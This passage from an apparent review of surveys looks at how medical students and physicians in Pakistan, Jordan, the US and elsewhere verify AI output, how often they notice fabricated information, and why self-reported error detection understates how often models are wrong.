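Groups that are more careful to check AI output don't always know more about how models fail. *The Verification Gap* (Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 373 medical students and professionals in Pakistan, recruited through social media in May 2026, about their use of AI in academic and research work. Physicians were less likely than students to say that they usually did not verify its output (56% against 74%). But 51% of the physicians and 41% of the students had never heard that AI can fabricate scientific information, a difference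 that could be due to chance. Resident doctors had the lowest rates on both questions: 46% said they usually did not verify output, and 28% had never heard of fabrication, so caution did not simply increase with seniority. In China, about half of 350 critical care doctors recognised "hallucination" as a limitation of generative AI, according to *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* (2026).

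### How students say they check

Estimates of how often students check a model's answers vary widely.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 157 medical students, United States | "how often do you cross-check or double-check the responses you receive?" | 45% do so about three quarters of the time or more |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | 49 medical students and residents, Illinois | How often they compare the output with textbooks or other validated sources | 67% do so most of the time or always |
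| Hoja and colleagues, 2025–26 | 300 medical students, Jordan | How they verify the information, with several answers allowed | 34% do not usually verify it |
| Sajjad and colleagues, 2026 | 99 medical students, Pakistan | How they check AI output before using it in academic work | 74% usually do not verify it |

(The years are when the surveys took place. The Pakistani figure covers only the students in that sample.)

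Some of the variation must come from the survey questions. The Pakistani students had to choose one description of their behaviour, and the option for not verifying also mentioned using AI to save time and effort. The Jordanian students could choose several methods, so someone who occasionally asked a classmate could count as verifying.

Some of those methods are also weak. The most popular, which 42% of the Jordanian students chose, was to ask the AI to base its answer on reliable sources such as textbooks. This may improve the answer, but it isn't an independent check, because the same model still writes the answer and may invent the source. Of the same students, 40% used textbooks or anatomical atlases, 24% asked classmates, 13% asked instructors, and 30% compared the answer with another AI or an online resource, though a second AI helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

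Interviews give more detail about how people decide that an answer is wrong. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users, not specifically exam candidates. Most said they could generally recognise a wrong answer, especially on a familiar subject. Others looked things up on Google or relied on intuition, and one sometimes suspected an error because "that was a weird way to say it". Earlier sections showed that odd wording is an unreliable clue.

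*Medical Students' Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman, 2026) reports the views of nine students in Bristol on NotebookLM, a Google tool that bases its answers on documents the user uploads. One student said they would compare an answer with a textbook and lecture slides. Another was more worried that the information might be unreliable. The researchers couldn't see how anyone had used the tool, so they treated these accounts as perceptions rather than a complete record of what students did.

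### Errors that nobody reports

People may well be better at recognising errors in subjects they know, as the experiments with learners also suggest. But they can only report the errors they noticed. That number depends on three things:

Errors noticed = answers read × share of answers that are wrong × error detection rate

Suppose a student has read 200 of a model's answers and remembers five errors. The model may have been wrong 5% of the time, in which case she caught half of its ten errors, or 25% of the time, in which case she caught a tenth of its fifty. Her experience would be the same in both cases, because the errors she missed looked like right answers to her.

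In Jordan, 41% of the students said they rarely received incorrect information and 9% said they never did. This could mean the model was accurate or that the students missed its mistakes. Another 25% were unsure or couldn't remember, which is probably the more realistic answer for someone who doesn't check the model's output.

Students may also misjudge how a model has affected them. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) cites research by Hayden and colleagues in which students did not seem to distinguish reliably between AI's helpful and harmful influence.

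People who notice errors in AI output don't necessarily start checking it carefully. In the Pakistani survey, 320 of the 373 respondents said that finding incorrect or fabricated AI output had changed how they used AI, but 221 said they usually did not verify its output, so at least 168 gave both answers. Asked about a case in which one AI-generated reference turned out to be fabricated, 54% of respondents said they would delete it and continue using the rest.

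Being asked about errors may change people's answers too. After completing the Pakistani survey, 46% of respondents said they were now more likely to verify AI output. Participants' trust in ChatGPT also fell during Gaba and colleagues' interviews, although they may have been responding to what they thought the interviewers expected. Students who know they should check may overstate how often they do, which would help explain why checking looks more common in some surveys than it did in Leicester. But no study compared the same students' survey answers with their behaviour.

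Observation doesn't rely on students' memories, but it doesn't by itself produce a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues describe the protamine error but don't report how many of ChatGPT's other answers were wrong, so readers can't calculate what share of the errors students caught. Researchers could calculate that share by saving every conversation in a class, having specialists mark the model's answers, and comparing the wrong ones with what students wrote before the tutor's review. They would also need conversations from revision at home, where students are most exposed to errors.
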